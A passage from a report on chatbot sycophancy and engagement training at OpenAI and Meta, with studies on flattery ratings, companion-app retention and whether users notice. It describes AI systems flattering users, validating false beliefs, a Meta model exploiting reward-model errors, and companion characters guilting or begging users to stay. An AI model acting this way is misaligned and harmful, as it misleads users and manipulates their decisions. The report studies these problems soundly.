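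Users had preferred HH in the test, but it still provoked a backlash. One possible explanation is that most users did like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and a loud minority can object to a version that the average user rates highly. Another is that people tired of the praise. A reporter for Fortune (2025) asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and enjoyed hearing about her "great instincts", until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. A thumbs-up that a user gave before tiring of the praise would still count in HH's favour.

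OpenAI favoured the second explanation. In its first statement after the withdrawal, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help with praise that people come to resent, but much less with reply B, the gently encouraging answer to the café owner, if she keeps liking such answers.

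### The version that stayed

OpenAI restored GG, a model from late March that the post-mortem describes as having "more balanced responses". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again for ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week.

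OpenAI's description and Altman's complaint can both be true, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still too flattering. After the public outcry, OpenAI withdrew HH, whose flattery was obvious, but left GG in place even though its own chief executive had criticised it. This is the most direct evidence in the episode that milder sycophancy can survive in a widely used product. The evidence is thin, however, because Altman gave no measurements and OpenAI, without a sycophancy test in its release process, had no routine way to establish how much more flattering GG was than earlier versions.

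GG also shows a practical difficulty in removing mild flattery. The sycophancy came with improvements that users had good reason to want. Reverting to an earlier version without it would have made ChatGPT worse at other things, and training a new version that kept only the improvements would have taken time.

### A cooler model and a target for daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Such thinking had become an urgent concern after reports of people in mental health crises during long conversations with ChatGPT. Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI began offering a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

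That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The company goals in a linked memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattery, by offering faster answers or new features. But in his message, Turley linked weak usage to the version that OpenAI had made less validating, so staff had an obvious reason to consider making it warmer. Letting users choose a personality also changes the problem somewhat, because a user who selects "friendly" knows that she asked for that tone. She may not expect it to affect how prominently the chatbot mentions the risks of her plan, though.

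OpenAI returned to user feedback within weeks. In early December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that this delayed work on advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that his memo called for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the extra engagement.

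Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that the memo also said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, tended to favour validation even for people who had misjudged a situation. A company that trains its chatbot to rank highly there may make it favour validation too, unless the company corrects for this.

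The available reporting does not establish that OpenAI lost users by making ChatGPT less flattering. Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that growth after GPT-5's release was weaker than the company had hoped. ChatGPT also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But Google was improving its rival chatbot, Gemini, over the same months, and ChatGPT, with over 800 million weekly users, had fewer people left to win over. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told staff early in 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, and gives no indication that renewed flattery was the cause.

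Demand for GPT-4o was intense but narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, which it put at roughly 100,000 people, still used the model every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire it on February 13, 2026. Some were deeply attached to it, and one wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Few users change a default, so the low figure is not evidence that most people disliked GPT-4o's manner. But the case shows that a product's most devoted users can be very different from the rest, which matters if their frequent visits and ratings supply a large share of the training data.

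### What OpenAI says it pursues

When Turley joined OpenAI in 2022, its staff judged their work mainly by whether a demonstration impressed people. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

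OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong repeated to the New York Times an argument OpenAI had made in August 2025, that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. The argument has some force, because people tend to come back to tools that work, and a company that ignored return visits would learn little about whether it was helping anyone.

Return visits can rise even when a company judges that quality has fallen. According to OpenAI's own records, users came back to HH more often, but the company then decided that it was worse than the version it had replaced. OpenAI says it has since changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

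Advertising has made these choices matter more. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced tests of labelled ads for American adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid one. It promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." An opinion column on Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the pledge about time the hardest of OpenAI's pledges to keep.

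Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, which covers only time spent, it could still try to get people to visit more often. The October goal was about the number of people who visit each day, and OpenAI has also presented record numbers of weekly and daily users as a sign of the business's health. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning to hear that her plans are sound adds little to time spent but counts as a user every day.

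Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned over ChatGPT ads in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she did not object to advertising itself but had deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy, and that she pointed to the unprecedented archive of candid conversations ChatGPT had collected. In her New York Times essay, quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she wrote that OpenAI already tunes ChatGPT to increase daily users, probably by making it more flattering. She attributed this to press reports, so her essay adds an insider's opinion but no new evidence that OpenAI uses flattery deliberately.

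In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ads had had no impact on "consumer trust metrics". This suggests that users do not mind the ads, but it does not settle whether advertising income changes how the chatbot talks, since users who do not notice a change would go on trusting it. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October 2026 a language model was interpreting what users wanted across several turns of conversation and running auctions for the ad space. Longer conversations give such a system more information, though this does not show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prolong them.

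People's requests have also shifted towards areas where flattery could matter more. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI figures showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that advice overtook writing. Someone who asks for a shorter email can judge the result by reading it, but the café owner may not learn for a year whether the advice she received was good.

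### Meta's engagement training

Makers of companion apps had already trained openly for engagement. In 2023 researchers at Chai, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to choose among candidate replies. They reported that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

Meta has since described a much larger effort, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight between then and April 2025. Unlike ChatGPT, these characters are mainly for entertainment and company, so the results may not apply to a general assistant.

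Engagement is difficult to train on directly, because it shows up over days of use and no formula connects it to the words of a single reply. Meta's team therefore used reward models as substitutes. The main one learned from the choices of trained annotators, who read a character's description and a conversation, then picked the more engaging of two replies. Others learned from users' behaviour to predict such things as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

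The team used these scores at two stages. First, models wrote several replies to messages from real conversations, and the highest-scoring replies became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then pushed the model further towards replies that the annotator-based reward model scored highly. The team gave the new version to a randomly chosen group of users for a seven-day A/B test and used their conversations in the next round.

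Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth was roughly the share of days in the test period on which the average user was active. Depth was the total engagement per user who was active at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement relative to the version in use. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

These results come from experiments on a product with millions of users, which makes them better evidence than a rise in usage over time. The breadth figures are more trustworthy than the depth figures. Depth leaves out inactive users, so it can change just because a new version attracts a different mix of people. If a version brought in many casual users who sent one message each, depth would fall even if everyone else talked as much as before. A seven-day test is also too short to distinguish lasting interest from novelty.

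Some of the gains came from pictures rather than from the way the characters talked. Letting users request pictures added 1.7% to breadth. The next version, which also let the model send pictures without being asked and included other improvements, added another 2.1%.

The characters became more positive between the first version and the fifteenth. The share of replies that a language model judged positive rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues describe the replies as more uplifting and supportive. Their measure cannot show whether the support was warranted, since congratulating someone on passing an exam or on quitting a job in anger would count as positive. They also did not test whether positivity caused the extra engagement. The paper does not measure manipulation, and its engagement figures do not show whether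 users ended up better or worse off.

### What Meta found wrong with users' signals

Meta's team decided against using thumbs-up directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this to what OpenAI had found with ChatGPT. However, users may have been rewarding the whole conversation rather than responding to praise, with the model associating their approval with the closing pleasantry because it came last.

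Users also tended not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, saving it for the concrete answer that followed. Models that predicted thumbs-up therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. For the café owner, a question about whether she could keep her job part-time might be the most useful reply, but it would earn little reward. The simulated users in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, however, tended to rate replies with questions more highly, which is a reason to be cautious about using simulations to predict what real people reward.

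Meta therefore used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores when selecting example replies, which limited their influence but did not remove it. The main reward still came from the choices of annotators, who were themselves choosing the more engaging reply.

Training pushed the reward too far in version 12. On messages from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But engagement breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model instead of becoming more engaging. Its replies also contained unusually many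 emojis. Meta then limited how often the reward model could favour a new version to 65%, and engagement rose again with the next three versions.

This failure is evidence that more training on predicted approval does not always make a chatbot more captivating. Past a certain point, users liked the result less. But Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. A version that increased engagement by flattering people in a way they enjoyed would have passed the same test, as HH passed OpenAI's A/B test.

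A chatbot's stylistic habits can also grow stronger even when the reward model does not score them. Meta's team removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the reward, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might spread in the same way, with one compliment making the next more likely, though the team did not test this.

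To deal with such habits, the researchers tracked features such as length, formatting and emoji use, and compared how often each appeared in preferred and rejected replies. They also found that the characters overused stock phrases, including "mind blown", which appeared in 3.2% of replies, and they reduced the repetition by 60%. A developer could count compliments with the same tools, but Meta's team was looking for overused phrases, and praise worded differently each time would not show up as repetition.

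## Whether people rate flattering answers higher and come back for more

OpenAI's and Meta's A/B tests measured what real users liked and used, but each new version differed from the old one in several ways, so the tests cannot show that flattery caused the results. Researchers can better isolate the effect of flattery by giving people chatbots that differ mainly in how agreeable they are, or by comparing conversations in which the same chatbot was more or less agreeable.

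Besides ratings and measured use, some of these studies record whether people say they intend to return. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), for example, measures this with a single item, on which people rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use the model again for similar questions. These stated intentions may not match people's later behaviour.

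### Ratings of an accurate chatbot and three agreeable ones

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was told to put accuracy before agreement, point out mistakes and skip unnecessary praise. The soft-sycophantic persona was told to affirm whatever was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising any concern, which is close to what reply B does with the café's finances. The hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say that users were wrong. The baseline persona had no extra instructions.

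The researchers first ran each persona through published tests:

| Persona | Replies that validated the user | Replies that accepted the user's framing | Correct answers after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 82% |
| Baseline | 78% | 50% | 60% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 45% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 9% |

On neutral questions, with no user pressing for an answer, all four scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions had changed how the model treated users but had little effect on its general knowledge.

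Two hundred people then discussed with one of the personas whether social media needs stronger moderation, whether a four-day working week should be standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. After each discussion they rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The objective persona averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. People also rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful than each of the other personas. The two sycophantic personas scored no better than the baseline on any of these measures.

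People might have disliked being contradicted, or they might have disliked how the objective persona did it. Its instructions called for directness and brevity as well as accuracy, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of style and accuracy. A persona that was just as accurate but warmer might have scored as well as the baseline. The objective persona may also have unsettled people. Participants ended 13.9% of their discussions with it less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although this difference was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. People changed their opinions at similar rates with all four.

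In a second experiment, 198 other people asked a persona for feedback on two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. People using the objective persona added an average of about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those using the soft-sycophantic persona. A language model graded the final emails without being told which persona had helped, and its grades showed no clear difference in quality. Agreeable feedback did not measurably harm the emails on a task this easy, so users would have had no reason to rate it lower. The researchers suggest that harder tasks might show a difference.

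### Whether default chatbots have reached a ceiling

Contrary to the worry, more flattery did not earn higher ratings in this experiment. One explanation is that the default model already flatters people as much as they want. In one test, the researchers compared the model's feedback on a poem, argument or piece of mathematics with its feedback on the same work after the user had said "I really like" it. Excluding ties, the default model's feedback became more positive 94.7% of the time, which left hardly any room for more of this kind of flattery. The rate was slightly lower for both sycophantic personas.

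The baseline could have been much more agreeable in other ways, as the table shows. The hard-sycophantic persona gave up correct answers far more readily than the baseline and accepted the user's framing far more often, yet its ratings were no higher. This suggests that people may stop wanting more agreement well before a model reaches the limit of how agreeable it can be. But participants in the policy discussions weren't pressing the chatbot to accept false answers to factual questions, so they may not have seen much of the difference.

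The rating scale also had a ceiling. The baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so many people must already have given it the top score and could not have rated a more flattering persona higher. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids this problem, because someone who would give both full marks can still prefer one.

The experiment was also too small to detect a slight preference. Each persona had about 50 participants, and the margin of error on a difference in satisfaction was roughly plus or minus a quarter of a point. If people's preference for extra flattery were as weak as in the worked example, where the flattering answer won 52.5% of comparisons, a standard calculation suggests that a study comparing ratings from separate groups would need around 2,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Naveed and Fain's results therefore make a strong preference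 for extra flattery unlikely, but they are compatible with a weak one, which training could still amplify.

For a company, the drop in ratings from the baseline to the objective persona may matter more than the lack of any gain above the baseline. If these results hold more widely, a company with an already agreeable chatbot has little to gain by making the chatbot more agreeable, but could lose approval by making it blunter and more accurate. Optimising for satisfaction would then preserve the chatbot's existing flattery. The complaints that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o fit this pattern.

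### Thumbs-up in real conversations with Claude

Participants in an experiment are paid to discuss topics that someone else has chosen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked at what people do when they bring their own problems to Claude. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of crowdworkers' preferences.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could lead users to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgements that are not really their own (value judgement distortion), or act in ways that conflict with their values (action distortion). For example, Claude might confirm someone's suspicion about a neighbour without evidence, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. They say "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user values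 or did afterwards. A Claude model graded each conversation from none to severe for each type of distortion, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software.

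Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically validating what they already thought, while outright fabrication was rare. Most of the flagged cases were far more serious than reply B. In some severe cases, Claude told users over dozens of messages that they were right to believe a conspiracy was stalking them. Under the grading guide, sycophancy and failure to challenge minor errors are mild, so reply B would probably be rated mild at most.

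To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 560,000 conversations that people had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three types, although the researchers do not state in the text how much higher. The pattern held across topics, so it did not arise just because people rate conversations about some topics, such as relationships, more generously than those about others, such as software.

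Ratings changed in some cases where the conversation contained signs of resulting harm. When users appeared to have made a value judgement or taken an action that was not their own, the thumbs-up rate fell well below average. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the researchers relied on expressions of regret to identify many of these cases. When users had come to believe something false, the rate stayed above average, probably because users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to complain about it.

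### Reasons to be careful with the thumbs-up result

The way the researchers chose conversations could explain some of the high ratings. They instructed the screening model to look for users who never pushed back and for "gratitude disproportionate to service provided". They also listed correcting the AI and questioning its suggestions as signs of healthy use. A user who is grateful and raises no objections is likely to give a thumbs-up regardless of what Claude did. The flagged group may therefore contain more satisfied users partly because their satisfaction made their conversations more likely to be flagged.

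Thumbs-up rose from 73% of ratings in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. The comparison pools all these months, so a larger share of the flagged conversations came from the later months, when users were rating everything more highly. Flagged conversations could therefore score a few points above the overall average even if users in any given month liked them no better than other conversations.

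Sharma and colleagues also caution that only some users leave ratings, that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. They argue only that if people noticed disempowering conversations and disliked them, the ratings ought to show it. Users do not seem to rate these conversations lower, but this does not show that they prefer them.

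The researchers also suggest that people may want to defer. Users often asked Claude directly what they should do or say, and someone who asks for a decision may be pleased to get one. Deferring is not wrong in itself, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users actively sought this kind of answer and usually accepted it. High ratings for a ready-made message to an ex-partner are therefore weak evidence about flattery. The ratings for reality distortion are more relevant, since it usually involved Claude validating the user.

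The study also measures use indirectly. For each topic, the researchers compared its monthly share of the rated conversations with the share of its conversations that had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The two rose and fell together in mental health and psychology, with a correlation of 0.92, but moved in opposite directions in software development, with a correlation of −0.92. Any two quantities that climb steadily over fourteen months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The researchers add that the pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowering conversations in every topic, as long as they disliked them less in some topics than in others.

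### What a reward model made of the same behaviour

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as one in which a user asks the chatbot to confirm a suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the one that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large pools of these replies. The share of selected replies that were disempowering stayed about the same as the pools grew.

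Optimising for this reward model did not make the problem much worse, which is a better result than the thumbs-up data would suggest. But although the reward model had been trained to favour honest replies, it did not reliably give lower scores to replies that validated false beliefs or made people's decisions for them. A company could not count on it to correct such behaviour if another part of training encouraged it.

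It can be hard to say which of two replies is worse. In one example, a tired, hungry user with a report due at five o'clock asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies say to eat first. One then sets a schedule of a ten-minute break and 45 minutes of work, while the other makes a suggestion and asks what sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and the researchers count the first as disempowering. Many people in that position would find the first more helpful. The researchers also admit that the model they used to judge the replies was inconsistent, sometimes judging identical advice differently only because one reply added a phrase such as "you know best".

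### What people say about coming back

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to use it again. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests that this effect depends on how the flattery comes across. Participants talked to chatbots that the researchers had made more or less sycophantic, then described the chatbot's manner and said whether they intended to use it. The correlation between how sycophantic they found a chatbot overall and whether they wanted to use it was practically zero (−0.01).

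That figure hides two opposite tendencies. People wanted to use a chatbot more when it seemed excited (a correlation of about 0.3) and less when it seemed obsequious, or fawning (about −0.2). Uncritical agreement made almost no difference. Trust also rose with excitement and fell with obsequiousness.

These are correlations between answers given by the same people, so how much someone liked a chatbot could have affected how they described its manner. Someone who found its advice useful may have called it enthusiastic, while someone who disliked the advice called the same manner fawning. If the difference is real, though, crude flattery added more of what put people off than of what attracted them, because people found the more sycophantic chatbots much more obsequious than the others but only moderately more excited. A developer who wanted people to return would then do better with something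 like reply B.

### What people do when a chatbot resists a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues measured use directly in their study of AI companions, the source of the cliffhanger described earlier. They first checked how popular companion apps respond when a user leaves. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a character and say goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies.

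Attempts to keep the user talking appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, which shows that a companion app can let people leave. The audit does not establish that any company deliberately trained its characters to keep users talking.

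The researchers then tested five of these tactics in their fifteen-minute chat experiment, in which participants could stay for up to ten minutes after saying goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved like this, on a scale of up to 100. The plain farewell was worded slightly differently in the two experiments.

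| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Cliffhanger | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

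Every tactic kept people talking longer than the plain farewell did, but three also made them significantly more inclined to quit the app. Begging quadrupled the number of further messages but raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70. A company that measured only the length of conversations would count this as a success, and might not notice the problem until users had left for good. The begging and the grabbed arm also made people more willing to warn others about the app and to say that the company deserved to be sued.

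The cliffhanger increased use more than any other tactic. When asked, people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but they were not detectably more inclined to quit or to complain to others. A company testing for both use and resentment would therefore be more likely to keep the cliffhanger than any of the other tactics.

People's replies help explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone replied to one of the five tactics. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant assured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Others offered to come back later in the evening.

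A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found the cliffhanger equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The researchers caution that tactics based on guilt might work better in a longer relationship, since participants had only just met this chatbot. Opportunities to use these tactics are also limited, because they depend on the user saying goodbye. In three collections of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye, though the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

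### From a longer conversation to a returning user

These experiments show that a few words from a chatbot can change how long people stay, but the words were hooks and pleas with little flattery in them. The experiments also measured only the next few minutes, so they don't show whether a person who stays another minute and a half to hear the end of a cliffhanger will open the app the next day.

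Naveed and Fain counted messages with more and less sycophantic personas and found no effect. Discussions averaged 3.6 exchanges with the objective persona and 3.3 with the hard-sycophantic one, a difference well within chance, and there was no difference in the writing task either. This is only weak evidence that flattery does not prolong use, because participants were asked to send at least four messages and to finish within about seven. They had little freedom to continue with a chatbot they enjoyed or to drop one they didn't.

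A direct test would randomly give users of a real chatbot versions that differed only in how much they flattered, then count how often each group returned. Ideally it would last for months, so that people could tire of the praise. None of the studies described here ran such a test. OpenAI's and Meta's A/B tests came closest, because they recorded whether real users came back.

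## Whether users notice

People who keep returning to a flattering chatbot might know that it flatters them and enjoy it anyway. The worry concerns people who do not know, and there are several things they could miss. For the café owner reading reply B, they are these:

| What she might miss | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The reply flatters her | A critical reading of the reply |
| The chatbot would have answered differently if someone else had asked about the same plan | The reply that the other person would have received |
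| The reply is changing her judgement | The decision she would have made after reading reply A |
| Ratings or usage figures favoured replies like this one | Information about how the company trained and chose the chatbot |

She could notice the compliment without suspecting that a sceptical investor would have received a blunter reply, or that having eight months of savings now seems less of a problem to her than it did. So evidence that people notice flattery doesn't show that they notice its effects. Philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be hidden to be manipulative.

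### Students who missed a sycophantic chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program and used a different chatbot each time. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one had been instructed to support whatever the student believed about the problem, right or wrong. The researchers varied only how much the chatbots agreed with the students, not how much they praised them, and did not tell the students that the chatbots differed.

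Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, a result statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. When using the sycophantic chatbot, they spent about 47% of their working time acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed their own mistakes, compared with 3% when using the less sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

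In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five had noticed one but put it down to the depth of the explanations, the formatting or the tone. Only seven described anything like sycophancy, such as a chatbot that reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives. The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice, combines the first two groups.

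Many students blamed themselves. One thought the work with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their questions were uninformed. Another thought the chatbot had suggested no alternatives because their questions were not open-ended. They were partly right, since the chatbot built on whatever the student gave it. But the students did not realise that the other chatbot would have corrected the same mistakes.

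Users noticed some of the consequences. On average, they rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it. But they did not attribute these differences to the other chatbot agreeing with them too readily.

Students who knew about sycophancy did not always recognise it. When the interviewers raised the subject, 12 students described everyday chatbots that changed their answers to agree with the user, but six of these students had noticed no difference between the two chatbots they had just used. Students who used chatbots more often or knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice a difference.

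The study was small, and all the students were beginners who could not easily tell when the chatbot was agreeing with a mistake. They also used each chatbot on a different program, so they never saw both answer the same question. But the result fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, in which people called a sycophantic chatbot objective about as often as a less sycophantic one.

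### People who do notice

Other studies seem to show that people do notice sycophancy. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 291 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot that had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on 16 statements. The researchers kept eight of these for the final scale, including "Showed excessive flattery" and "Supported A's viewpoint" (A was the user). On those eight, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 for sycophancy and the challenging ones 2.70.

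That is a very large difference, 2.32 times the typical spread of ratings within each group (Cohen's d). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a flattering chatbot would be higher than one of a challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. When the researchers repeated the study with 295 new people and different conversations, the difference fell to 1.57 and the percentage to about 87%.

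Readers saw a wide gap between the two chatbots in uncritical agreement and fawning. The gap in excitement was only 0.46, which corresponds to about 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Excitement was the part of the flattering manner that least distinguished the two chatbots, and it was also the part associated with wanting to use the chatbot.

Some users catch flattery without a researcher's help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a forum on Reddit, written between July and December 2025. Some users had learned to recognise stock phrases, such as an opening "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Others had devised tests:

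- They proposed ideas they knew were bad, to see whether ChatGPT would object. The owner of a start-up tried this with weak business logic and received support every time.
- They pretended to be someone else.
- They put the same question to Claude, Gemini or a different version of ChatGPT.
- They reworded a question. One user explained that asking whether bananas are an allergen, after mentioning feeling unwell, draws a worried answer, while a neutral question about the food's benefits and drawbacks draws a balanced one.

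Users cannot tell from a single reply whether the answer depends on who is asking or how the question is worded, but they may find out by posing as someone else or rewording the question.

The researchers found these posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy. The sample is therefore mostly people who had noticed something, so it cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users notice. Some noticed late. One user was convinced that a project would succeed, then concluded that this confidence came from ChatGPT's flattery and gave up the project.

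### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is how strong the flattery was. The readers in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* saw chatbots told either to flatter or to challenge, with nothing in between. The flattery that ChatGPT's users complained about in April 2025 was also blatant, while Reply B is much milder.

But the strength of the sycophancy cannot explain everything, because the students also missed strong sycophancy. When Bo and colleagues tested their chatbots on 80 questions that contained a mistaken belief, a language model judged the sycophantic one more validating 90% of the time. The students were busy fixing a program, and one recalled being too absorbed to notice any difference. The readers only had to judge the chatbot's manner, and their questionnaire explicitly mentioned flattery. They were also reading praise meant for a stranger, which is probably easier to recognise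 as flattery than praise for one's own ideas.

Comparing answers also helps users notice flattery. Most of the Reddit users' tests produced a second answer, and OpenAI's testers could compare the April update with earlier versions. Comparison isn't always necessary, since each reader in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* saw only one conversation, but it matters more when the flattery is slight or nobody has mentioned it.

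In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 adults under 30 11 scenarios, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative reply to the same question. They asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. When a reply to a question about bedroom lighting slipped in products to buy, 31 of the 34 objected. Only 17 objected to a reply that gave a user an inflated estimate of their IQ.

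The participants had a much better chance of noticing flattery than users normally do, and half of them still did not flag it. However, the researchers counted people as recognising a technique only if they found the reply manipulative, and some participants noticed the compliments but took them for politeness. The 17 who did not flag the flattery therefore include people who missed it and people who noticed it but thought it harmless. One participant, who knew little about AI, said she would have assumed that the chatbot was right about her intelligence.

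### How many exchanges it takes to detect a slight tilt

Even an attentive user has a problem if every reply is defensible on its own. Suppose that half the plans a user describes deserve encouragement, and an honest assistant encourages her 50% of the time. A tilted assistant encourages her 60% of the time. No single reply gives the tilt away, so she has to count. The number of exchanges she needs is

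((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

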